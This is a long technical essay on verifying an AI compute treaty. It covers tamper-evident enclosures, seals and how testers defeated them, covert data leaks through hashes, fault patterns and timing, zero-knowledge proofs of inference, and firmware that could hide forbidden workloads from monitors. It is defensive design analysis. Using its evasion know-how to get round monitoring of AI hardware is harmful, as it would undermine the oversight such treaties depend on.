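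The Americans built two prototypes of such systems. Both had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when diagnostic information was unavailable, so finding the causes took a long time. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. A similar problem could arise if two guarantee processors disagree, because explaining the mismatch might require data that the operator wants to keep secret.

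The parties also never settled how to authenticate the equipment. Thomas Shea, who had led the IAEA's work on the project, asked how one party could check a device without making it less credible to the others, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from VCDNP, a Vienna disarmament centre. Each side wants to be the last to handle the device. One solution is for the host to certify several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one to use and another to take home and examine. This would be easier with AI modules because factories would produce them in large numbers.

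In 2002, new administrations in Washington and Moscow declared the initiative a success and ended it. Neither government went on to negotiate the agreement with the IAEA that would have put the system into use. But work on AVNG continued. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States funded the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built and demonstrated it.

The demonstration took place in June 2009, more than eleven years after the experts began. Politics may explain much of the delay, and a determined effort could be faster. But AVNG only had to check three unchanging properties of plutonium, whereas Nvidia, at its annual pace, would release eleven generations of accelerators in the same time.

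## Enclosures and seals that reveal tampering

A module that both blocs designed, built and tested still sits in the operator's building, where the operator could unplug or bypass it unless an enclosure prevents this. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues also put all of the accelerator's memory inside the enclosure, so anyone trying to bypass the interlock must first damage the enclosure.

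Accelerators have little physical protection of their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a RAND report's finding that the chips' existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Vendors designed those features for cloud companies whose customers share machines. A company trying to avoid a licence fee would mostly attack the firmware and software, but a state can also take the hardware apart.

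How strong an enclosure must be depends on the agreement. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what a prover has already done. Promises about future use require a tamper-responsive one, because a prover that has decided to leave the treaty no longer cares whether inspectors find the damage.

### From a single chip to a whole hall

The boundary can go around anything from one chip to an entire building. A small boundary has less surface to attack, and each break-in gains the attacker less. A large one is easier to fit to existing equipment, but failures inside it will be more frequent. The table estimates how frequent, based on the failure rate Meta saw when training Llama 3. A restart probably fixes many of these failures, so repairs would be less frequent than failures.

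| Boundary | Accelerators inside | What an attacker has to get through | Cooling | Average time between failures inside | Adding it to existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | A sensor layer on the silicon | All the heat has to pass through the layer | 5.7 years | Not practical |
| Board | 1 | A small box with a few cables | Coolant or heat crosses the wall of the box | 5.7 years | Hard, since each board needs its own design |
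| Tray | 4 | A larger box with more connectors | Pipes or air cross the wall | 17 months | Easier if trays have standard sizes |
| Rack | 72 | A cabinet with thick cables and pipes | Uses the rack's own pipes | 29 days | Fairly easy |
| Pod of eight racks | 576 | Walls, doors and ducts | Large pipes and ducts | 3.6 days | Easy |
| Hall | 100,000 | A building with staff and deliveries | No change | 30 minutes | Easiest, since the walls already exist |

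A chip-level boundary is probably the hardest to defeat, because an attacker would need equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes configurable chips with a layer of sensors bonded across the entire back. The chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this layer. AMD plans to begin production in the first half of 2028. These chips perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's rate. They are too slow to replace a leading accelerator, but one might serve as a guarantee processor if both blocs were willing to trust AMD.

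If the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, the fast NVLink cables stay inside it, so the module does not have to encrypt their traffic. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that process the most sensitive models. That standard is meant to protect the owner from outsiders, but a treaty enclosure must also protect the module from tampering by the owner.

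Monthly failures are a problem in an enclosure that nobody is supposed to open. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few fail. Spares suit Nvidia's NVL72, where accelerators communicate through central switches, better than Google's grid layout, where a dead accelerator disrupts the routes between others. At the rate in the table, a rack would have about 38 failures over three years, so spares would be enough only if restarts fixed most of those failures.

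For pods, MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks. Cables, air and water enter through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, and a plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor. MIRI estimates that the materials, including jammers and power filters, would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks. The metal is mainly meant to block hidden signals, and the enclosure has doors for maintenance, so detecting an intruder would depend on seals, cameras and guards.

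*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests leaving a gap of at least a few feet around each pod and monitoring the area with cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers. These could detect an intruder without revealing what the accelerators are computing. The report also proposes sealing a military's accelerators inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a joint facility, and the owner would then move it to a secret location while the container kept sending evidence that it was still closed. Harack and his co-authors call this idea highly speculative. One problem is that the verifier could set off a minor earthquake and locate the container from the time its sensors registered the shock.

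### How a box can detect a hole in its wall

The most established sensor is a conductive mesh, a thin wire that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall, leaving gaps too narrow for a drill. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the wire's resistance, which changes if someone cuts or damages the wire.

The circuit can also measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring wires hold at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the distance between the wires and the material around them, so a metal probe can alter it without cutting anything. A newer method sends a very fast pulse through the mesh and compares the echoes with a stored pattern. A prototype published in 2026 does this with less than €10 of components and uses an ordinary circuit board as the mesh. It detected every attack in its designers' tests, including attempts to solder tiny wires to the mesh.

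Radio sensing monitors the space inside the box. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a design in which one antenna transmits and another receives. The received signal depends on how the waves reflect off everything in the box, so an intruding object changes it. A monitor compares the signal with a reference and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This avoids wrapping a whole server in mesh, but the waves have to reach every corner, and the monitor has to tolerate changes caused by moving fans. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype used only metal probes.

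The original radio design also assumed that attackers could not predict how their intrusion would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might practise on a copy or simulation of the box. A state that owns thousands of identical servers could easily do this. The paper adds a panel whose reflections the system can change electronically, which makes the radio pattern harder to predict.

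All of these sensors need power. If they run on a battery, an attacker may try to wait until it is empty. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by using tiny manufacturing variations, which nobody can reproduce exactly, to generate a key. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures in which the wall itself is the PUF:

1. After closing the box, the circuit inside measures small variations across the mesh, such as differences in capacitance.
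2. It converts the measurements into a key and uses this to encrypt the module's secrets, including the key that signs its certificates.
3. When the power goes off, the key disappears. Only the encrypted secrets and the wall remain.
4. At the next start, the circuit measures the wall again. If the wall is intact, it obtains the same key and unlocks the secrets.
5. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements produce a different key, and the secrets stay locked.

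A hole in the enclosure alters the circuit's measurements, and the module can then no longer sign certificates, so the verifier will notice even if no inspector sees the hole. Temperature and age also alter the measurements slightly, so the circuit has to correct for small changes. An attacker may try to keep the damage small enough for the circuit to correct.

Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the same circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has generated the key. The unlocked key also passes through ordinary wires and memory cells, where an attacker with a fine enough probe could read it. Designers can arrange those parts so that an attacker can't reach them without destroying the PUF.

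Sensitive sensors will sometimes raise false alarms. If each of a data centre's 100,000 enclosures raised one false alarm a century, the data centre would still have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. This matters most if an alarm automatically erases keys or disables an accelerator.

TamperSec, a company founded to protect AI hardware, is trying to turn such methods into a product. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that the company's enclosure prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, and so stops attackers from stealing models or disabling governance mechanisms. This is a very strong claim, and the post includes no test results to support it.

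### Getting the heat out

Most research on tamper-resistant hardware deals with small, low-power devices such as smart cards, whose designers can embed the electronics in resin. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Removing that heat with a 10°C rise in coolant temperature takes about 100 litres of air per second, or 1.7 litres of water per minute. Liquid cooling therefore needs much smaller openings, which makes the enclosure easier to design.

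The boundary could go between the chip and the metal plate that cools it. Everything outside the chip then stays accessible for repairs, but all the heat has to pass through the sensor layer. If 1,200 watts spread evenly over 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick would make the chip nearly 400°C hotter. The same thickness of silicon would add only about half a degree. A silicon sensor layer like AMD's is therefore much more promising than a plastic mesh, although AMD designed its layer for a different kind of chip.

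The other option is to put the cooling plate inside the box. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to carry the heat through the wall:

- Air could flow through a metal-coated foam with no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's shape.
- Coolant pipes could pass through the wall, perhaps with a similar porous barrier inside them.
- Coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the box and pass its heat to a second loop outside. No liquid would cross the boundary.

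The closed loop leaves the fewest openings, but the box would also need a pump, another part that can fail where nobody can reach it.

### What an inspector compares

Passive seals have no sensors or power supply. They only have to show an inspector whether anyone has opened the box since the last visit, so the inspector needs a record of how the seal looked when it was new. A serial number or hologram is poor evidence because a forger can print another copy, whereas a random pattern is much harder to reproduce.

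*Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an assessment of a handheld computer designed to be open to inspection, describes two patterns that can reveal tampering: the paper fibres in a sticker and the glitter in nail polish painted over a seam. The inspector photographs the pattern and later uses the photograph to check whether each speck is still in the same place. MIRI proposes a more robust version, in which the verifier's own electronics would sit in clear resin full of reflective particles. The pattern cannot reveal changes made before the resin set or attacks that leave the case closed, such as deducing a key from the device's power use.

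Nuclear inspectors often seal a container by threading a fibre-optic loop through its handles or bolts and fixing both ends in a small seal body. In the COBRA seal, the loop is a bundle of plastic fibres, and closing the seal leaves only a random selection able to carry light. An inspector shines a light into the bundle and compares the pattern of bright dots with a photograph taken when the seal was closed. Cutting the loop and fitting a new one would produce a different pattern. Electronic versions send light pulses around the loop and record the time of every interruption, so they can also show when someone opened the container.

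A loop seal protects only the parts it passes through, so if it holds a rack's door shut, inspectors still have to check the hinges, back panel and floor.

### How often testers defeated seals

The best-known tests come from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 seal designs, several of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team learned to spoof all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to 198 more.

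The team published results for 244 designs, from simple mechanical seals to high-tech electronic ones, whose prices vary by a factor of 10,000. About 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. The table gives figures for the fastest attack on each design.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise it | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
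| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.09 | $0.62 |

Expensive seals took barely longer to defeat than cheap ones. On average, each extra $100 in price added 27 seconds to the attack time, and the correlation between price and attack time was 0.10.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can break some seals but expect that doing so across much of a data centre would be hard to hide. The Los Alamos figures suggest that it would take little labour. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators fills about 1,400 NVL72 racks. With one seal per rack, at 43 seconds each, one person could open and reseal them all in about 17 hours. Cameras, guards and surprise visits would therefore have to create the risk of getting caught.

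Seals can still be useful despite these test results. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people installed and inspected the seal than redesigning it. Another 27% had feasible but more demanding countermeasures. DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reproduces seal testers' list of common myths, including the claim that seals have no value because people can defeat them all. The testers were also specialists who chose the easiest attack on each design and did not have to get past guards first.

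### Why nobody can open a jointly sealed box alone

A verifier's seal reveals tampering by the prover. It does nothing to reassure the prover, who may worry that an inspector will open the box and plant a transmitter. If both sides seal the same box, each can detect the other's tampering. They could do it like this:

1. Both sides inspect the open box and agree on what is inside.
2. They close it, and each fits its own seal across every opening.
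3. Each side photographs its seal with its own camera and gives the other a commitment to the photograph.
4. At later visits, each side compares its seal with its own photograph.

If the prover opens the box, it can replace its own seal perfectly because it made the original and controls the photograph. But it also has to break the verifier's seal, whose random pattern it cannot recreate. The prover's seal protects it from the verifier in the same way. The commitments stop either side from later substituting a different photograph to support a false accusation.

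A party's own seal offers no protection against that party, so only seals that the attacker doesn't control count. If a box has k of these, and inspectors miss tampering with each one with probability q, the chance that they all miss it is

q^k

provided the misses are independent. If q is 10%, three seals reduce the chance of a miss to 0.1%. If one of the three other parties is secretly helping the attacker, only two seals count and the chance is 1%.

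Independence is the weak point. Three seals of the same design share the same flaws, and the Los Alamos team could typically repeat an attack for nine cents. Even different seals may all fail if the attacker cuts through an unsealed wall, or if a long repair gives it time to work on every seal. Inspectors may also check less carefully when they know that others will look too. Suppose there is a probability c that a shared weakness defeats every seal at once. The chance of missing the tampering becomes

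c + (1 − c)q^k

| Seals outside the attacker's control | Independent, q = 10% | With a 2% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Using more than two seals barely helps. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a similar approach to electronic monitoring, with separate keys for the chips, network switches and sensors inside an enclosure. It argues that a state might steal one key but would struggle to break several systems without triggering an alarm. This is plausible if the systems differ, but much less so if one company supplied them all.

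An attacker can also practise defeating a seal. If there is a 10% chance that it has mastered the seal, there is about a 10% chance that it can open 1,000 boxes sealed this way without detection. Treating the 10% chance as independent for each box would wrongly suggest that this was practically impossible.

More seals also cannot make up for too few inspections. Suppose an attacker opens 100 boxes, and inspectors check a random 1% of all boxes, with a 50% chance of missing tampering at each seal. With one seal per box, they have about a 39% chance of catching the attacker. Three independent seals per box raise this to 58%, and even perfect seals would raise it only to 63%. Keeping one seal per box but checking 5% of the boxes raises it to about 92%.

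### The seals that the IAEA and Euratom share

The closest working precedent is in Europe, where the IAEA and Euratom, whose inspectors work for the European Commission, both check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the 1992 New Partnership Approach, they share seals, cameras and other equipment at many sites. Both helped shape the Electronic Optical Sealing System, a fibre-optic loop seal that records when someone opens it. Each inspectorate must still reach its own conclusion from the shared evidence.

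This shows that two institutions can rely on the same seal for years. However, these two are partners checking a third party, the plant's operator, and neither gains if the other misses something. In an AI treaty, one of the parties sealing the box would also be the operator. A shared seal counts as only one seal in the formula above, so a flaw in it would mislead both inspectorates.

To guard against shared flaws, the IAEA can require two safeguards on every plausible route for diverting material that would be very hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in sealed storage casks. The two safeguards must work independently and must not share a way of failing, so inspectors might combine two different types of seal, or a seal and a camera. Rival states could adopt the same rule and each choose a different type of seal for the same rack.

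### What the highest certification covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. Level 4, the highest, requires an envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction and that immediately erases unprotected keys when it detects any. The device must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to make chips malfunction.

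In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly known break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how their defences work, so the devices are hard for a rival state to assess. The American and Canadian governments run the programme that issues the certificate, so a Chinese official might trust it no more than a vendor attestation.

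The rating covers devices that protect cryptographic keys, which are much smaller and cooler than a rack of accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending such standards to AI hardware, with added requirements for high performance and for preventing information leaks through signals such as power use.

Even then, Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They cannot estimate the cost per device, which may matter more for a treaty than whether a break is possible. If opening one enclosure unnoticed cost $100,000, getting into 10,000 individually enclosed accelerators would cost $1 billion. If each enclosure held 72 accelerators, it would cost about $14 million.

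## Keeping the module from leaking models and workloads

A device inside an intact enclosure can still send out the data it reads. A guarantee processor can read an accelerator's memory, including a model's weights, and a network tap receives customers' conversations. The verifier relies on this hardware and may have built it, so the prover has to assume that the hardware is designed to steal secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, and call for extensive vetting and tight limits on monitoring devices.

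The verifier could steal the prover's data through the link that carries the module's findings. The warden on the data centre's outgoing traffic is meant for a different threat, a prover that smuggles out its own results.

### Hashes that nobody can guess

The most basic protection is to send the verifier only hashes of the data. The data can't be computed from a hash, but someone who has the hash can test a guess by hashing the guess and checking whether the two match.

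Cankaya and colleagues show that this could be serious if the tap hashes each token separately. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If the rest of the packet is predictable, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and use the resulting table to identify each token from its hash. Today's packets usually also contain details the verifier may not know, such as the time of the response, but future formats might leave these out to save space.

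Hashing more tokens together makes guessing harder. If each token has V plausible values and the attacker can compute N hashes, it can try every sequence of up to

n = log N / log V

tokens. A Bitcoin-mining chip can compute about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. With V at 200,000, that covers sequences of 3.9 tokens. Real sentences are more predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the chip covers almost 7. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

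Longer groups do not help if the verifier already has a specific guess. For example, if it suspects that the prover is training on a particular public dataset, it could split that dataset into packets the same way, hash them and look for matches.

A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number, called a salt, into the data before hashing:

c = H(s, m)

Here m is the data, s the salt and H the hash function. With a 256-bit salt, testing one guess about m would mean trying up to 2^256 salts. The prover later gives both s and m to the evaluation environment, which recomputes c. The commitment still binds the prover, because finding a different s and m with the same hash is infeasible. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving that an AI company ran the model it advertises, salts every entry in the record of a computation.

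The Secure Gateway Device does not use salts, but engineers could add them. The prover would have to supply them, because a salt that the verifier knows hides nothing from it. The prover could save storage by generating them all from one secret key, but anyone who stole the key could then test guesses against every hash. The tap's hash processor would also have access to the salts, so the prover would still have to check what it sends.

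### Checking every bit that leaves

A hash looks like random noise, and so does encrypted stolen data. A corrupt hash processor could therefore send secrets in place of hashes. The prover would notice when it recomputed the hashes, but that might be too late, because one false 256-bit hash can hold an entire encryption key. However, the output has to pass through the prover's re-timer, which can release signals in batches, so the prover could hold each batch until it has confirmed all the hashes.

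In Cankaya's design, the taps sign their hashes and the guarantee processors sign certificates. The prover cannot recompute these signatures, because only the signing device has the private key. Many signature methods also use a new random number for each signature, and a corrupt device could choose that number to hide data in the signature. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message would remove this choice.

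The re-timer converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward with the prover's own laser. This removes signals hidden in the light itself, such as slight changes in wavelength. A second splitter lets the verifier's hash processor check that the prover has not altered any hashes at this stage.

### Following a challenge through the evaluation environment

Hashes can keep the data secret, but some computer has to examine the data to check a declaration. Cankaya's evaluation environment uses at least three computer systems, which might fit in three racks inside the prover's data centre. They connect to outside networks only through controlled links. The prover trusts one system, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The systems come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible.

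1. The verifier sends the hashes it wants to challenge through a one-way link. The prover monitors both ends of the link with splitters to confirm that nothing travels back.
2. The prover supplies the original data, its index and the details needed for replay. Splitters give all three systems identical inputs.
3. Each system reassembles the data, checks them against the hashes and replays the declared computation.
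4. Each system then applies the agreed tests, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
5. The systems compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.
6. If they agree, the answer passes through the prover's re-timer and goes to both parties. When everything is in order, it can simply repeat the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has. Otherwise, it can list the hashes of the suspicious data.

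If the verifier's system outputs part of a model instead of a verdict, its output won't match the ordinary verdict from the other two systems, so nothing leaves the module. For the same reason, the prover's system cannot approve a violation by itself. Requiring all three to agree protects secrets better than a two-out-of-three vote, which would let the verifier and a dishonest third party release whatever they liked. However, it also lets any one system block an answer.

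Comparing the three systems' outputs cannot catch a flaw in the checking program, because all three would run it correctly and produce the same harmful output. Both parties therefore have to inspect the program itself. Inspection is feasible for a program that tests whether a model is on a list, but much harder for an AI inspector that judges how people used a model. Cankaya mentions one such inspector that can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Whoever chooses the questions can still learn a lot from such short answers, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one item from a million.

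The verifier may also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which might contain dangerous knowledge. A prover that knew the test in advance could also train its model to pass without respecting the rule's purpose. Keeping the test secret conflicts with Cankaya's design, where the prover's system receives the same inputs as the others and so would see the test.

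Harack suggests that confidential computing, which uses protected compartments in commercial chips, could let both sides keep their secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has demonstrated a version with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Harack thinks existing products are probably good enough for commercial models but does not assume that they could withstand an attack by a great power. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The prover would have to send its data there, whereas Cankaya's local environments keep even encrypted data inside the prover's building.

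### How much a yes or no can reveal

The parties can limit the damage from a corrupt environment by capping the number of different results the verifier could observe. A set of n yes-or-no answers has 2^n possible patterns, so it reveals at most n bits. An audit of 3,200 challenges would probably detect misreporting in 0.1% of records, and it would reveal at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes.

Honest answers would usually reveal much less, because the verifier expects almost all of them to be "yes". The limit matters when the checking program has a hidden flaw that makes its answers encode a message. Releasing one answer for the whole audit would cut the limit to a single bit. If one record fails, identifying it among the 3,200 takes about 12 more bits (log₂ 3,200 ≈ 11.6).

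This count covers only the content of the answers. Cankaya, citing work by the cryptographers Yen and Joye, warns that a corrupt device can also send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, which makes the comparison fail. It may be able to send more by choosing which challenge to spoil. If the verifier can see which challenges failed, and the parties tolerate up to f faults among n challenges, the choice can carry

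log₂ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, f)]

bits, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i challenges from n. With three tolerated faults in 3,200 challenges, this is about 32 bits.

The timing of each answer and the number of hashes from the taps can also carry a message. Even an uncompromised tap that sends one hash for every 150 packets shows the verifier how busy the data centre is, which might reveal a product launch or a sudden military demand.

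The table gives upper limits for one day with 3,200 challenges, assuming the verifier can distinguish 1,000 possible times for each answer and 1,000 levels of traffic each second.

| What the verifier observes | Most it could reveal in a day | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate yes or no for each challenge | 3,200 bits | Give one answer for the whole audit (1 bit) |
| Which challenges failed, with up to three faults | About 32 bits | Report only the number of faults (2 bits) |
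| The time of each answer | About 32,000 bits | Release all answers at a fixed time |
| The number of hashes each second | About 860,000 bits | Send one hash per fixed interval, regardless of traffic |

These remedies make checking harder. One hash per interval might cover a huge amount of data at a busy time, and the verifier would have to challenge all of it together. Hiding which challenge failed makes it harder to tell a broken component from an attack. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate, above which an investigation begins, but leaves open how much leakage they should accept.

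A leak of 400 bytes a day may seem harmless, since stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take almost 7 million years. Cankaya guesses that the prover's own outgoing traffic could be limited to 100 bits per second, which would let 400 bytes through in 32 seconds.

The two limits differ because each cheater needs to send out a different amount of data. A prover that hides a large workload usually has to get a large volume of results out of the building. The verifier's system in the evaluation environment already has access to the model, the training data and customers' conversations, and can run programs on them, so it can search for one valuable fact and send only that. Three bits could reveal to a rival which of eight known training methods a company uses, and 256 bits could give away an encryption key. Cankaya therefore warns that even a single-digit number of bits could matter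 here. But guarding three racks this strictly is much easier than guarding a whole data centre.

### Proofs that need no evaluation environment

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to show the data to any of the verifier's hardware. Such a proof lets the prover convince the verifier that secret data satisfy a public statement without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the prover could show that a committed model produced the answer that has a particular hash. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan that could replace the evaluation environment when they become practical.

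Systems differ in their details, but a typical proof works like this:

1. The prover rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers.
2. It commits to the weights and the intermediate results.
3. It hashes these commitments to produce random numbers that it could not choose in advance. The numbers determine which combination of the equations it has to prove.
4. The prover sends short calculations based on the committed values, and the verifier checks them. A false result anywhere would almost certainly upset the random combination.
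5. Random masks hide the real values in these calculations.

The main obstacle has been computing time. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to Cankaya. Sampling makes even this feasible for a large data centre. An audit of 3,200 sampled passes would take one GPU about 30 days, so 30 GPUs could finish it in about a day.

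Two systems from 2025 generated proofs for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an older system on the same hardware. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports a time of under 25 seconds for the other system, zkGPT.

Much larger models followed in November 2026. Anthropic released FlashProve, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" as a possible use. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a second system and compares it with FlashProve.

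| System | Model | Speed on one GPU | Time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds (A100) | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches (H100) | 0.009 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (RTX PRO 6000) | 0.023 seconds | No |

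At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 windows of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. This makes Plan B much closer to practical than Cankaya's calculations suggest, which rely on zkLLM. By default, though, FlashProve checks only the token that follows each window. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

Sable proves whole replies but is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a secret model's weights, and an audit of 3,200 a day would reach that number within a week. FlashProve's commitment to the weights also lasts for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 windows per batch, the same daily audit would use it up in about 14 years.

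Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic. Sable's whole-number version of its 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions, so an honest prover might be unable to prove some of its real answers. Song points out that these failures leak information because they depend on hidden values inside the model. Over many requests, the pattern of failures could reveal something about those values, much as deliberate faults could in the evaluation environment.

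FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this by proving random parts of the original computation and allowing for rounding. It is at an earlier stage, and part of its zero-knowledge argument is unfinished. Song reports that proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds. At the default settings, a company could fake just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and take longer.

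A treaty would need a proof that also covers the tap's hashes, because otherwise the prover could prove a computation unrelated to its recorded traffic. Proving ordinary hash functions takes a lot of computation, but *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a faster way to prove large batches of them.

Proofs of training are less mature. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates its proving times by adding up the times from tests of individual operations on synthetic data, rather than proving a full training run. Zero-knowledge proofs also do not solve Harack's problem of secret tests, because the prover has to know the computation it is proving. Those tests might still need an evaluation environment or something like it.

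### Is the module a new way in?

A prover might object that any device a rival helped build gives that rival a new way to extract data. Cankaya agrees that the system should be at least as secure as the data centre it monitors. He considers three ways a malicious verifier could get data out: through the monitored fibre, through a physical signal such as radio, or by recruiting inspectors and guards.

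The objection is weaker than it appears for network taps, because the prover can stop a false hash even if the verifier fully controls the tap's hash processor. To leak data, the verifier would need a second route out of the building, such as a hidden radio transmitter that could evade the prover's searches and sensors. Recruiting a person may be easier. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, but inspectors could still leave with information in their memory, which a splitter cannot copy.

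The objection is stronger for the evaluation environment, which brings the prover's most sensitive data together with programmable computers that the prover does not trust. Those computers need electricity, repairs and new software, and each of these needs could provide a way in or out. Cankaya lists secure installation, power and data entry among the unsolved problems. Each additional environment is also another place where a leak could occur.

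The archive of customers' conversations that the prover keeps for later challenges is another risk. Even if every module is honest, the verifier's spies could try to steal the archive without touching the module. Cankaya would let the prover shrink the archive by recreating some data on demand, but the prover would still have to store the customers' requests.

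## What still depends on the accelerator's firmware

Even a sound module in an intact enclosure may have to rely on what the accelerator reports about itself. The vendor's firmware produces those reports, so relying on them can require trusting the vendor, which the module is meant to make unnecessary.

False reports from the firmware could help either side. Chinese verifiers might suspect that Nvidia's firmware hides forbidden work in American data centres, and American verifiers might suspect the same of Huawei's firmware in China.

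### What a module can establish about a black box

The table takes six claims that a verifier might want to check and treats the accelerator as a black box.

| Claim | What external hardware and inspectors can establish | What needs a true report from the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips are present | The number of sealed chips, and their type from rounding differences in their results | The identity of a particular chip, unless inspectors track it by its seal |
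| What they exchange | All data that cross an interlock or tap | Traffic that stays inside the boundary |
| How much they computed | An upper limit from the number of chips, and the size of any declared job | The actual number of operations, and the clock speed |
| Which model ran | Whether sampled answers match the declared model | Very little, if the prover keeps the right records |
| Nothing else ran | Limits on hidden results, free memory and spare capacity | What the chip did in any time the records leave unexplained |
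| A chip will stop when told | Whether the module has cut off its data or power | Stopping one job while the chip stays on |

The upper bound on computation is too loose to be much use by itself. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them could exceed a limit of 10^26 operations in under six days. The verifier needs to know whether a site broke the limit, and the bound shows only that almost any large site could have.

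Stopping a chip is easier, provided the module controls something the chip needs. Cutting the power stops the chip whatever its firmware does. If the module only withholds data, the chip can keep working on whatever it has already loaded.

### Where the vendor's firmware gets in the way

An external device that reads the accelerator's memory depends on the vendor's components to return the real contents. False data need not look suspicious, because it could be consistent with the declared job while leaving out a second job running beside it.

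Performance counters have the same weakness, because they also report through firmware. Confidential computing can remove both sources of information. An H100 in this mode blocks memory reads. It also disables its counters because an attacker could use them to infer secrets, according to Edgeless Systems, a company that makes confidential-computing software. This helps protect customers who distrust the data centre, but it also makes it harder for an inspector to check what those customers are doing. Nvidia had to write new secure firmware and microcode to create the mode, so the vendor's code also determines what an outsider can see.

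The parties to a treaty could not rewrite that code themselves, because the chip would reject it without the vendor's signature. A chip with rollback protection also rejects versions older than the one it has recorded. Adding a more trustworthy counter would require the vendor's help. Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, so the verifier has to consider firmware that the vendor never wrote as well as the vendor's own.

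### Which vendor powers survive isolation

Putting the accelerators in a sealed enclosure and routing their only outside link through a module that both sides check would remove many of the powers that Chinese regulators complained about in the H20 dispute, but not all of them.

| Vendor power | Inside the enclosure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving location reports or other data | Mostly cut off | Both sides check the only exit |
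| Sending a shutdown command | Mostly cut off | A trigger could still arrive inside an ordinary request |
| Installing new firmware remotely | Mostly cut off | The vendor has no direct connection to the chip |
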